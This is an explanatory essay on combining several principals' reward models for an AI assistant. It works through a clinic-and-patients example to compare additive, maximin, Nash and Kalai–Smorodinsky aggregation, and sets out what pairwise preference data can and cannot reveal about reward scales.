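# Combining several principals' reward models when only the ordering is known: can bargaining do without comparable utilities?

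## Several principals, several reward models, and what can be compared

Preference aggregation is the study of how to get one decision out of several people's preferences. Economists and philosophers developed it for voting, negotiation and welfare policy. It now matters to AI developers too, because one AI system often answers to several principals, the people or groups whose preferences it should serve. Developers usually represent each principal by a reward model, a function that scores responses to a prompt, with higher scores for responses the principal prefers. They fit this function to the principal's choices between pairs of responses. When there are several principals, the developer needs a rule for combining their reward models. The obvious rule is to add the scores. Bargaining theory, the branch of game theory about which agreement a group of parties should reach, supplies other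 rules, and the most famous of these do not need the parties' scores to share a scale. Whether that helps depends on how much of the information in each reward model the developer trusts.

Many training pipelines pool everyone's comparisons into a single reward model without openly choosing an aggregation rule. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the pooled model still contains such a rule, which results from the sampling scheme, the model of the labels and the loss function. Fitting one reward model per principal at least lets people inspect the rule.

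Suppose a health-information assistant serves a clinic and a patients' association. A patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets. The assistant can refer the patient to a pharmacist (the referral), explain the risk in two sentences and then refer them (the summary), or explain everything, including doses (the full answer). The clinic's reward model gives these responses 4, 3 and 1. The association's gives them 5, 8 and 11.

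| Response | Clinic | Association | Sum | Sum with clinic's scores doubled | Sum with clinic's scores squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | 4 | 5 | 9 | 13 | **21** |
| Summary | 3 | 8 | 11 | **14** | 17 |
| Full answer | 1 | 11 | **12** | 13 | 12 |

With the original scores, the full answer has the highest total. Doubling the clinic's scores makes the summary's total the highest, and squaring them instead makes the referral's the highest. In all three cases, the clinic prefers the referral to the summary and the summary to the full answer, and the association's scores stay the same. Any of the three responses can therefore have the highest total, depending on a feature of the clinic's scores that doesn't affect which response it would pick from any pair.

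### One principal's gaps

Doubling and squaring change the scores in different ways. Doubling is an affine transformation, which replaces a utility u with a·u + b, where a is positive. (Economists call a number that represents a preference a utility, so a reward is a utility.) An affine transformation changes only the unit and the zero point. In the clinic's original scores, the gap between the referral and the summary is 1, and the gap between the summary and the full answer is 2. Doubling makes the gaps 2 and 4, so their ratio is still one to two.

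Squaring is only a monotone transformation, meaning a strictly increasing change of a utility, so it keeps the ordering but may change every gap. (Squaring is increasing here because all the clinic's scores are positive; with negative scores it could change the order.) The gaps become 7 and 8, so a clinic that seemed to mind the second step twice as much as the first now seems to mind them about equally.

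Ordinal information is what every monotone transformation preserves, which is only the ordering. Cardinal information is what every affine transformation preserves, which includes the ordering and the ratios between one principal's utility differences.

For a single person, a ratio of utility differences can be interpreted through choices between gambles. Nash (1950) adopts this interpretation in *The Bargaining Problem* from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who had given it a few years earlier. Suppose the clinic is indifferent between the summary for certain and a gamble that yields the referral with probability 2/3 and the full answer with probability 1/3. If expected utility is to predict such choices, the summary's utility must be two thirds of the way up from the full answer's to the referral's. Scores of 1, 3 and 4 for the full answer, summary and referral meet this condition,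 and so do 2, 6 and 8. Scores of 1, 9 and 16 do not, because they describe a clinic with different preferences about risk, which would be indifferent if the probability of the referral were 8/15. As Nash notes, preferences over gambles therefore determine a utility only up to an affine transformation.

Gambles are common in this setting because training produces a policy, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) define in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* as a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. Standard training raises the policy's expected reward and penalizes drift from a reference policy, the model as it stood before training on rewards. Expected reward depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order, which later causes problems for methods meant to use only the ordering. A further question is how far pairwise comparisons, as opposed to choices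 between gambles, can determine those gaps.

### Two principals' gaps

Even if the gaps between the clinic's utilities are meaningful, and the association's are too, we still can't add the clinic's utilities to the association's. The gambles show that the clinic loses twice as much utility when the full answer replaces the summary as when the summary replaces the referral. They don't show whether the clinic loses more than the association gains when the full answer replaces the summary. That is a question of interpersonal comparability, which people often confuse with cardinality, probably because adding utilities requires both.

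Either can hold without the other. The standard way to track what information the numbers carry is to list the transformations that leave that information unchanged. This approach goes back to the economist Amartya Sen, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets it out in detail. If two sets of numbers carry the same information, a rule that respects that information has to treat them alike. The numbers carry more information when fewer transformations are allowed.

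| | No comparison between principals | Comparison between principals |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinal** | Each utility may undergo its own monotone transformation. Rule: DiBS | All utilities undergo the same monotone transformation. Rule: maximin |
| **Cardinal** | Each utility may undergo its own affine transformation. Rule: the Nash solution | All utilities share the same multiplier a, though each may have its own b. Rule: the sum |

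Maximin picks the response whose worse-off principal is as well off as possible. On the original scores, the lower score is 4 for the referral, 3 for the summary and 1 for the full answer, so the referral wins. It still wins if we take the square root of every score, because applying the same increasing function to every score doesn't change which of any two is lower. But if we add 100 to the clinic's scores alone, the association becomes the worse-off principal for every response, and the full answer wins. Maximin doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, but it does need levels to be comparable across principals, so that we can say whether the clinic at 4 is worse off than the association at 5.

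With the sum, by contrast, adding 100 to the clinic's scores raises every total by 100 and changes no choice. But taking the square root of all the scores changes the totals to about 4.24 for the referral, 4.56 for the summary and 4.32 for the full answer, so the summary overtakes the full answer. The sum therefore works with arbitrary zero points but requires cardinal gaps measured in a common unit. In the right-hand column of the table, "comparable" refers to levels for maximin and units for the sum.

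*The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on training language models for users who disagree, nonetheless defends addition with a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose each user's preferences over gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and so do society's. Suppose too that society treats users symmetrically and is indifferent between two gambles whenever every user is. Then society must rank gambles by the sum of the users' utilities. This is a reason to add utilities rather than, say, multiply them, but it does not supply the unit. Each user's utility is still defined only up to its own affine transformation, so "treats users symmetrically" has no definite meaning until somebody decides which of the clinic's utility functions to compare with which of the association's.

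One could try to create a common unit by rescaling each reward model so that the principal's worst response scores 0 and the best scores 1. In the example, this gives totals of 1 for the referral, 7/6 for the summary and 1 for the full answer, and doubling the clinic's scores no longer affects them. But choosing this normalisation is a moral decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Daniel Hausman's objection that people's favourites differ in how much they burden others, and that it isn't obvious that someone content with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar are equally well off when each gets what they want. A principal with extravagant tastes would benefit from this rule.

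The ordinal cell without comparison is the hardest to fill. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for it that uses no utility values, the Direction-based Bargaining Solution (DiBS). A mediator asks each party only for its favourite option and for the direction in which it most wants to move from the current proposal. Direction and distance must be defined, so the options need coordinates, such as the shares of a stock portfolio. The rule therefore cannot be applied to three separate responses like those in the clinic example.

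### Bargaining problems and invariance

The Nash solution's place in the cell for cardinal utilities without comparison needs explaining, because Sen showed that cardinal information alone does not avoid Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, the result that no acceptable rule turns individual orderings into a social ordering. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, state a version of Sen's result. If a continuous social ranking favours whatever makes everybody better off, and ignores each person's unit and zero point, then it follows the preferences of one fixed individual.

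The proof uses Arrow's requirement that the social ranking of two options depend only on people's utilities for those two options. The clinic scores the summary 3 and the referral 4. Squaring turns these scores into 9 and 16, but so does the affine transformation 7u − 12. For any two scores and any monotone transformation, some affine transformation has the same effect on both scores. A rule that compares options two at a time and is unaffected by affine transformations is therefore unaffected by all monotone ones, so it cannot use the cardinal information it is given.

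The transformation 7u − 12 matches squaring at 3 and 4, but not at 0. Suppose the assistant gives no answer when the principals fail to agree, and both reward models score this outcome at 0. Squaring leaves 0 unchanged, whereas 7u − 12 sends it to −12. No affine transformation matches squaring at 0, 3 and 4, so a rule that always takes the no-answer outcome into account can give different results under the two kinds of transformation.

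Bargaining theory builds exactly this third point into its description of the problem. A bargaining problem has two parts:

- The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that the parties could reach by some agreement. In the example it includes (4, 5), (3, 8) and (1, 11), with the clinic's utility first. Nash also lets the parties agree on a gamble, which fills in the points between these.
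- The disagreement point is the combination of utilities they get if they reach no agreement, here (0, 0).

A solution is a rule that picks one point of the feasible set for every such problem. The Nash solution picks the point that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. The products are 20 for the referral, 24 for the summary and 11 for the full answer, and no gamble among the three exceeds 24, so the Nash solution is the summary. Doubling the clinic's scores doubles every product, so the summary's product is still the largest. Unlike the choice that maximizes the sum, the Nash solution is unaffected by this rescaling, and nobody has to decide how much a unit of the clinic's utility is worth to the association.

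Squaring the clinic's scores is another matter. The products become 80, 72 and 11, and the referral overtakes the summary. (With gambles allowed, the solution becomes a mixture of roughly 69% referral and 31% summary.)

So we need to say which transformations a solution is invariant to. Kıbrıs (2004), in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*, gives the general condition as F(f(S), f(d)) = f(F(S, d)), where S is the feasible set, d the disagreement point, F the solution and f a list of transformations, one per party. Transforming the utilities and then solving must give the same result as solving and then transforming the answer, so the parties reach the same agreement however their preferences are written as numbers. A solution is scale-free if this holds for every list of affine transformations, and ordinally invariant if it holds for every list of monotone ones. Every affine transformation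 is monotone, so every ordinally invariant solution is scale-free. The converse is false, and Nash's solution is the standard counterexample. The other classical rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. It is also scale-free but not ordinally invariant.

Loose claims that bargaining rules "don't need comparable utilities" often ignore this difference. It would not matter much if reward models could be wrong only about their unit and zero point. But Gupta and colleagues list learning from human feedback as a source of distortions that are monotone but not affine, along with parties exaggerating their utilities to tilt the result. If the clinic's reward model is right up to an affine transformation, Nash's 1950 solution works without comparable utilities. If the model is right only about the ordering, the Nash solution still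 gives a definite answer, but that answer depends partly on gaps between reward values that have no basis in the clinic's preferences.

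## What preference data reveal about a reward function

How the developer obtained the gaps between rewards in the clinic's model determines whether those gaps have any basis in the clinic's preferences. Developers usually record choices between pairs of responses to the same prompt, and rarely ask principals about gambles. If people always picked the response they preferred, these records would contain only an ordering. But people often choose differently when shown the same pair again, and nearly everything a reward model contains beyond the ordering comes from an assumption about this inconsistency.

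### Choice frequencies and the Bradley–Terry model

The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model (1952), in which a principal picks response A over response B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's reward minus B's. This logistic function is the model's link function, which turns a difference in reward into a choice probability. If the clinic's scores are 4 for the referral, 3 for the summary and 1 for the full answer, it picks the referral over the summary 73% of the time, the summary over the full answer 88% of the time, and the referral over the full answer 95% of the time.

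A developer who trusts the link function can invert it to recover the score gap d from choice frequencies, because d is the natural logarithm of the odds. Odds of 73 to 27 give a gap of about 1, and odds of 88 to 12 give a gap of about 2. Squaring the scores would make the gaps 7 and 8, and the clinic would pick the referral over the summary 99.9% of the time. The frequencies therefore rule out squaring. The premise that a reward model is right only up to a monotone transformation is too pessimistic in this case, because only an added constant is left undetermined. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove a version of this for neural networks: under regularity conditions, the fitted reward converges to the true one up to a constant as comparisons accumulate.

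Each prompt usually has its own such constant. Adding 10 to the score of every response to the ibuprofen question leaves the differences between those scores unchanged, and if labellers never compare answers to different questions, the data don't tie one prompt's constant to another's. This doesn't matter when choosing among responses to one prompt, but it means that a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another is no evidence that the clinic is happier with the first answer. The data can also leave some differences between responses to the same prompt undetermined. As Rawat notes, the data identify reward differences only on the comparisons they cover, so if no chain of comparisons connects two groups of responses, each group has its own constant.

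The phrase "as comparisons accumulate" also obscures how few comparisons there are in reward modelling, where a given response typically appears in only one. By contrast, on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models, Sun and colleagues count more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, with each model taking part in over 26,000 on average. Nobody observes the clinic choosing the referral 73% of the time, so the network's estimate of that figure comes from choices between similar responses. The gaps therefore depend on how well the network generalises, as well as on the link function.

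### The unit is the noise

Bradley–Terry data supply the unit that utilities normally lack, but that unit is defined by how the principal labels responses. One unit of reward is the difference at which the principal picks the better response 73% of the time. Doubling the clinic's scores would therefore change the predicted frequency for a one-unit difference from 73% to 88%.

Suppose the true difference in utility is Δ and the choice probability is the logistic function of Δ/b, where b measures how noisy the principal's choices are. The data then determine only Δ/b. Sun and colleagues mention in passing that one can absorb such noise constants into the utilities. This is harmless with one principal, but with two it can change which response has the highest sum. If the association's volunteers label late at night and their choices become twice as noisy, its scores of 5, 8 and 11 shrink to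 2.5, 4 and 5.5, up to an additive constant. The totals change from 9, 11 and 12 to 6.5, 7 and 6.5, so the summary replaces the full answer, the association's favourite, even though the association's true utilities haven't changed.

These differences can be large. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reports that, in a dataset of perceptual comparisons, the slope relating choice probability to the size of the difference between the items varied sixfold between evaluators. Sun and colleagues' calculations are consistent with this. If the utilities of the sampled responses follow a normal distribution, the share of correct labels depends on the annotator's skill multiplied by the spread of the utilities, so a skilled annotator judging similar responses and a clumsy one judging very different responses can both be right 67.5% of the time.

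The unit of reward is even stranger when the principal is a group. In Sun and colleagues' reading of the Bradley–Terry model, each annotator's choice is deterministic, and the randomness comes from which annotator the developer asks. A gap in the group's reward then measures how divided its members are, which is closer to the margin of a vote than to strength of preference. The gap is about 1 if 73% of members strongly prefer one response, but it has no upper limit if all of them prefer it, even slightly.

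A developer could still treat one unit of noise as worth the same for every principal. Like scaling each principal's scores from 0 to 1, this normalisation is a moral decision. It gives more weight to principals whose labellers are consistent.

### Noisy, noiseless and lottery comparisons

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) give the fullest account of what different kinds of comparison determine about a reward function. Their agent acts over many steps and receives a reward for each. A trajectory is a complete run, a fragment is a finite piece of one, and the return is the sum of the rewards, with later rewards discounted. Assuming unlimited data, they ask which changes to the reward function would leave the data unchanged.

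- Theorem 3.8 concerns noisy comparisons of fragments, with logistic noise of known strength. These determine the reward of every step that can occur, without even a free constant. The reason is that a fragment may be empty. An empty fragment has a return of zero, so comparing a single step with nothing fixes the level of that step's reward.
- Theorem 3.9 concerns noisy comparisons of complete trajectories. Here one can move reward between steps, provided that every trajectory's return changes by the same constant. One can also change the reward of steps the agent never reaches. In terms of returns, this is the Bradley–Terry constant again.
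- Theorem 3.10 concerns noiseless comparisons of fragments. These always leave open multiplication of all rewards by a positive number. At most they leave open every monotone transformation that keeps zero at zero. (The rewards of impossible steps are free in either case.) Both extremes occur, depending on the environment.
- Theorem 3.12 concerns comparisons of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over complete trajectories. These determine the return up to an affine transformation, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

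The range in Theorem 3.10 arises because rewards are summed over steps. Without discounting, two steps worth 3 each beat one step worth 5, by 6 to 5, but if each reward is squared, the single step wins by 25 to 18. An ordering of sums therefore contains some information about the gaps between rewards, and in some environments enough to determine the ratios of those gaps. At the other extreme, a chatbot that gets one reward for a whole response has no steps to sum, so noiseless comparisons can't distinguish its reward function from any monotone transformation of it. This is the setting in which the premise of ordinal information is exactly right.

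Noisy comparisons can be more informative than noiseless ones. A perfectly consistent clinic would pick the referral over the summary 100 times out of 100 whether the gap in reward was 1 or 7. A clinic with logistic noise would pick it about 73 times out of 100 if the gap was 1 and nearly always if it was 7. Mistakes are more frequent when the gap is small, so their frequency measures the gap. But Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the precise structure of the noise. If a labeller misclicks one time in ten regardless of the gap, every pair splits 90 to 10, and the frequencies reveal only the ordering.

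Theorems 3.9 and 3.12 also share a questionable assumption, that one function governs both noisy choices and choices between lotteries. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, call a utility "relatively cardinal" if it is unique up to an affine transformation only within a given format of representation. Bradley–Terry rewards are relatively cardinal. If v = e^r, where r is the reward, the same choice probabilities become v(A)/(v(A) + v(B)), which depends on ratios of v instead of differences in r. Both formats fit the same data equally well, and Sun and colleagues call v the utility and r its logarithm.

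For the clinic, r is 4, 3 and 1, while v is about 55, 20 and 2.7. The summary is two thirds of the way from the full answer to the referral on the r scale, but only one third of the way on the v scale. The two scales describe clinics with different attitudes to gambles, and no number of comparisons between single responses can tell them apart. The Nash solution needs the utility that governs gambles, so even perfect Bradley–Terry data may give the wrong gaps between utilities.

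Noisy choices between gambles could show whether a function that explains choice frequencies also obeys expected utility. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, building on work by John Dagsvik, gives conditions under which a single function can do both. The most important is that, given two choices between pairs of gambles, mixing all four gambles with the same additional gamble, in the same proportion, never reverses which choice is more lopsided. To rely on this result, a developer would have to ask labellers to choose between gambles over responses, which ordinary preference datasets do not contain.

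### When the link function is unknown

People's inconsistency may not follow the logistic function. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, therefore assumes only that the choice probability is some unknown increasing function of the difference in reward.

With three responses and an unknown link function, the clinic's frequencies of 73%, 88% and 95% show only that the gap between referral and summary is smaller than the gap between summary and full answer, and that the gap between referral and full answer is the largest. The original gaps of 1, 2 and 3 satisfy this, and so do the squared scores' gaps of 7, 8 and 15, so a suitable link function makes either set fit perfectly. Cubing the scores gives 64, 27 and 1, with gaps of 37 and 26 in the wrong order, so the data still exclude some monotone transformations.

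Comparing more responses rules out more reward functions. Suppose a long summary is added, and the clinic picks the original summary over the long summary 73% of the time and the long summary over the full answer 73% of the time. Equal frequencies mean equal gaps, whatever the link function. The original summary is then two equal steps above the full answer and one such step below the referral, which restores the ratio of one to two. The squared scores (16, 9, 4 and 1) no longer fit, because their gaps are 7, 5 and 3.

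The economist Gérard Debreu proved the general result behind this in 1958. As Ryan presents it, choice probabilities depend on utility differences if two conditions hold. First, a principal picks a over b at least as often as a′ over b′ exactly when it picks a over a′ at least as often as b over b′. Second, the options cover every intermediate probability: if the principal picks a over b with probability at least π and a over c with probability at most π, then there is some option d such that it picks a over d with probability exactly π.

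Because gaps add up, reward functions that fit the same data can differ only in limited ways. If two reward functions both fit the data, some increasing function m must convert gaps in the first into gaps in the second. Under both functions, the gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, so m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). If the responses are varied enough for this equation to hold across the whole range of gaps, m can only be multiplication by a positive constant. Kallus uses this argument to show that the data determine the reward up to one positive multiplier shared by all prompts and an additive constant for each prompt. Suppes and Winet had reached the same kind of uniqueness in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, using a principal's ordering of differences without mentioning probabilities.

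Not knowing the link function therefore means losing only the reward function's unit, which was never comparable between principals anyway. Kallus also shows that the unknown unit makes no difference when training for a single principal maximises reward under a fixed limit on drift from the reference policy. If every reward model were wrong only in its unit, and if its reward differences also determined the principal's choices between gambles, a scale-invariant rule such as Nash's would be enough, without ordinal invariance.

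The assumption that choice probabilities depend only on utility differences is the problem. Ryan points out that models of this type fail to fit the well-known finding that people rarely choose an obviously worse option. If the clinic compares two copies of the summary, one with a typo, it will pick the clean copy almost every time, though little is at stake. It may waver between the referral and the full answer, where much more is at stake. The frequencies then reflect how easy the comparison is. If the probability of choosing a response merely rises with its utility and falls with the other's, and need not depend on the difference, only the ordering of utilities can be recovered. Ryan (2019), in *Stochastic EU*, notes that a response's probability of beating some fixed opponent can then serve as its utility, as can any monotone transformation of that probability.

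Without some assumption about noise, even the order is in doubt. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, show that picking one option more than half the time need not reveal a preference for it. If the clinic's momentary utility difference is +1 on 60% of occasions and −3 on the other 40%, it picks the first response 60% of the time but values that response less on average, by 0.6. Response times can help, since strong preferences tend to produce quick choices. If the clinic's minority choices are slow enough relative to its majority choices, they cannot reflect large utility differences in the opposite direction, so the majority choice does reveal the preference.

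Xing finds a similar problem even when every majority is correct. In a three-item example, A is better than B and B is better than C, but B's advantage over C is easy to see while A's is hard to see. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first because B beats C so convincingly. In practice, votes from Chatbot Arena contain cycles that are too large for sampling noise to explain and that no single reward function can represent.

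### Richer models and richer data

Developers can relax Bradley–Terry in a more structured way by letting the noise differ between responses. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) analyse reward models that assume normally distributed noise and learn a mean and a standard deviation for each response. They show that pairwise comparisons cannot identify such a model, because adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number, does not change any choice probability.

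Fang and colleagues remedy this by adding two fixed quality thresholds, called anchors, and collecting labels for whether each response exceeds them. With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that exceeds the lower one with probability 84% and the upper one with probability 50% must have a mean of 1. The lower threshold is one standard deviation below that mean, so the standard deviation is also 1. In general, the two probabilities give two equations for two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation. The anchors give the numbers a definite unit, but that unit is the distance between the thresholds, which Fang and colleagues take from the scores of an external reward model or a judge. Two principals' numbers become comparable only if "good enough" means the same to both of them, and whether it does is the original problem of interpersonal comparability.

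If the noise in different responses is correlated, pairwise comparisons are not enough to identify the model, but *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that best-of-three choices are. Graded labels such as "slightly better" order the gaps in reward only roughly until someone assigns them numbers. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. The label then represents a choice probability, so any assumption about the link function applies to it too.

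### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly to be useful for improving them. Their requirement, which they call order consistency, is that for any two prompt–response pairs, the learned reward should be higher for the truly better one. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward meets it. They therefore train ordinary classifiers to predict whether a response wins its comparison, and use the output as a reward. That output depends partly on which other responses it was compared with, so differences between rewards have no fixed meaning, but on their argument this doesn't matter.

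The order of rewards is enough for best-of-n sampling, a common use in which the system generates several responses and returns the one with the highest reward. It returns the referral whether the scores are 4, 3 and 1 or 16, 9 and 1. Sun and colleagues name sampling-based optimisation and contextual bandits, in which each prompt is a separate decision, as settings where order suffices. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) takes a related approach to training under an unknown link function, estimating only the sign of a difference in value, not its size.

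The argument covers one principal choosing among responses to one prompt. It does not cover adding two principals' rewards, as the squared scores showed, or standard training, which uses expected reward. It can also fail for one principal when a task has several steps with uncertain outcomes. Skalse and colleagues note that ordinal information is then insufficient even for finding the best policy, because the agent has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one.

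### Different transformations for different prompts

Sun and colleagues define order consistency across prompts as well as within them, so a single monotone transformation links the true and learned rewards for all prompts. Datasets that only compare responses to the same prompt provide no evidence for a single transformation, because each prompt could have its own.

Suppose the developer must choose one style, cautious or detailed, for both the ibuprofen question and a second question about missed doses. The clinic's utilities for the cautious and detailed styles are 4 and 1 on the ibuprofen question, and 2 and 4 on missed doses. The cautious style therefore has the higher total, 6 to 5. Adding a constant to both scores on either question raises both totals equally, so the ranking stays the same. But suppose the ibuprofen answers are harder to judge, which makes labellers' choices noisier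 and shrinks the fitted scores on that question to half their proper size. The totals become 4 for cautious and 4.5 for detailed, so the clinic's reward model ranks the detailed style higher even though the clinic prefers the cautious one.

No test on the comparisons would expose the error. Xing shows that if attention is equal across all the comparisons in a connected set, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly and the reward is only rescaled. When labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt is a separate set and can have its own scale without producing a cycle. The distortion is also unlikely to be random. Xing is concerned with differences that are large but hard to notice, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. The learned gaps are too small on such prompts, where the stakes may be high.

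A model that could treat every prompt separately would escape the problem by answering one question cautiously and the other in detail, but training does not allow full separation. In the setup that Kallus studies, the limit on drift applies to the average over prompts, so the policy moves furthest from the reference policy where reward gaps are large. Multiplying the rewards by a different factor for each prompt therefore changes the resulting policy, even though using the same factor for all prompts would not. If the transformations can be any monotone ones, the data can establish that the clinic prefers one policy to another, where each gives one fixed response per prompt, only if the first policy's responses are at least as good on every prompt and better on some. This matters for bargaining because an obvious compromise is for each principal to give way on the prompts it cares less about,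 and the data do not identify those prompts.

Comparisons across prompts might restore the link. Sun and colleagues recommend them for a different reason, which is that answers to different questions tend to differ more in quality, and under their assumptions this makes labels more accurate. But a labeller who prefers a good answer about ibuprofen to a poor one about missed doses has not revealed which question matters more. The developer would do better to show the clinic the current answers to both questions and ask which one it would rather see improved. This resembles a question that Suppes and Winet devised for measuring utility differences. As Baccelli and Mongin recount it, a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer chooses whether to trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender.

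The table lists what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward function, assuming unlimited data and, except in the last row, a correct model of the noise.

| Data | Transformations left open |
|---|---|
| Choice frequencies within prompts, known link function | A constant for each prompt; the unit is the principal's noise |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments, known logistic noise | None for steps that can occur |
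| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, known logistic noise | One constant added to every return |
| Comparisons of lotteries over trajectories | Any affine transformation of the return |
| Choice frequencies, unknown link function, probability depends only on differences, rich set of responses | One positive multiplier for all prompts and a constant for each prompt |
| The same with few responses | Any transformation that keeps the order of the gaps |
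| Choice frequencies, learned variance | At least a common constant and a common multiplier; none once there are two anchors |
| Choice frequencies that depend on both utilities but not only on their difference | Any monotone transformation |
| Noiseless comparisons of single responses, across prompts | One monotone transformation for all prompts |
| Noiseless comparisons of single responses, within prompts only | A separate monotone transformation for each prompt |
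| Choice frequencies with no assumption about noise | Even the order may be wrong |

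## The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't depend on the unit or zero point of each party's utility, but they do depend on the rest of the utility function, which several kinds of preference data leave partly undetermined. Suppose the clinic and the patients' association must agree on how detailed the assistant's answers should be, on a scale x from 0 (a bare referral) to 1 (everything, including doses). The clinic prefers 0 and has utility −x², while the association prefers 1 and has utility −(x − 1)². If they fail to agree, each gets a utility of −1, the same as under the other's favourite option. The numbers come from Gupta and colleagues, who use them to show that both solutions change when one party's utility is transformed monotonically.

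### The formulas and their yardsticks

A party's gain is its utility u minus its disagreement utility d. Here the clinic's gain is 1 − x², and the association's is 1 − (x − 1)², or 2x − x².

The Nash solution maximises (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) among outcomes that neither party finds worse than disagreement. In the example, (1 − x²)(2x − x²) is largest at x = 0.5, where each party gains 0.75.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also needs m, the highest utility a party could get from any agreement that leaves nobody worse off than disagreement. It picks the Pareto-optimal outcome (one that no alternative improves on for one party without hurting another) at which

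(u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂).

The best feasible gain, m − d, is 1 for both parties in the example, so the condition is 1 − x² = 2x − x², which again gives x = 0.5.

The two solutions often differ. For the three ibuprofen responses, using the original scores and counting no answer as 0, the best feasible gains are 4 for the clinic and 11 for the association. The Nash solution is the summary, which gives the clinic 75% of its best gain and the association 73%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution equalizes these percentages with a gamble that yields the full answer about 3% of the time and the summary otherwise.

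The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution measures each party's gain against the largest gain feasible for that party, so it can depend on options that are not chosen. If the developer ruled out every level of detail above 0.6, the association's largest feasible gain would fall to 0.84 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would drop from 0.5 to 0.435. The Nash solution would stay at 0.5.

Both solutions depend on the disagreement point. If the clinic's loss from disagreement were 1.5 instead of 1, the Nash solution would move to 0.584 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to 0.551. Ordinary preference data determine rewards only up to an additive constant for each prompt, so they don't reveal this loss unless labellers also compare responses with the disagreement outcome.

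### Why units and zero points drop out

If we rescale each party's utility u to a·u + b, where each party has its own positive a and its own b, its disagreement utility d becomes a·d + b. Its gain is then (a·u + b) − (a·d + b) = a(u − d), so b cancels.

The multipliers factor out of the Nash product as one positive constant, a₁·a₂, so the same outcome still has the largest product. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky ratio, each principal's multiplier scales both the gain and the best feasible gain, so it cancels and every ratio is unchanged.

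Two simpler rules lack this property. One maximises the sum of the parties' utilities. The other, the egalitarian rule, gives all parties the largest equal gain possible. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, uses it as an example of a rule that treats payoffs as comparable between parties. The table shows the level of detail each rule selects for three versions of the clinic's cost, with the association's cost unchanged.

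| Rule | Cost x² | Cost 2x², disagreement cost 2 | Cost x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.590 |
| Egalitarian | 0.5 | 0.732 | 0.618 |
| Nash | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.596 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.618 |

Doubling the clinic's costs helps it under the sum, which then counts each of its losses twice. It hurts the clinic under the egalitarian rule, because its gains look twice as large and it must give some up to restore equality. A developer unsure of the clinic's unit would not know whether the error favored the clinic or hurt it. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't depend on the unit, but the last column shows that they do depend on the shape of the cost function.

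### The axioms

Nash derived the product from conditions that a solution ought to satisfy. In Kıbrıs's terms there are four:

- Pareto optimality: no feasible alternative makes one party better off without hurting another.
- Symmetry: if exchanging the parties leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal utilities.
- Scale invariance: the solution is scale-free.
- Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, it is still the choice. Nash's successors often call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

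The proof that only the Nash solution satisfies all four axioms is short for two parties. Scale invariance lets us choose units in which the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product of utilities is (1, 1). Every feasible outcome then lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If one lay above it, a gamble giving that outcome a small probability, and (1, 1) otherwise, would have a product above 1. We can therefore enlarge the feasible set to a symmetric set with that line as its upper edge. Symmetry and Pareto optimality make (1, 1) the solution of the larger set, and contraction independence makes it the solution of the original set too.

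Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, objected to contraction independence because a solution that satisfies it can leave a party worse off when its opportunities improve. Suppose the clinic and the association can reach gains of (8, 0), (0, 8), (6, 6) or any gamble among these. The Nash solution is (6, 6). Someone then drafts a new response worth (8, 5). Neither party's best gain changes, and for any given gain to the clinic, the association can get at least as much as before. But the Nash solution moves to (8, 5), because the product of the gains is 40 there and only 36 at (6, 6), so the association's gain falls from 6 to 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stays at (6, 6).

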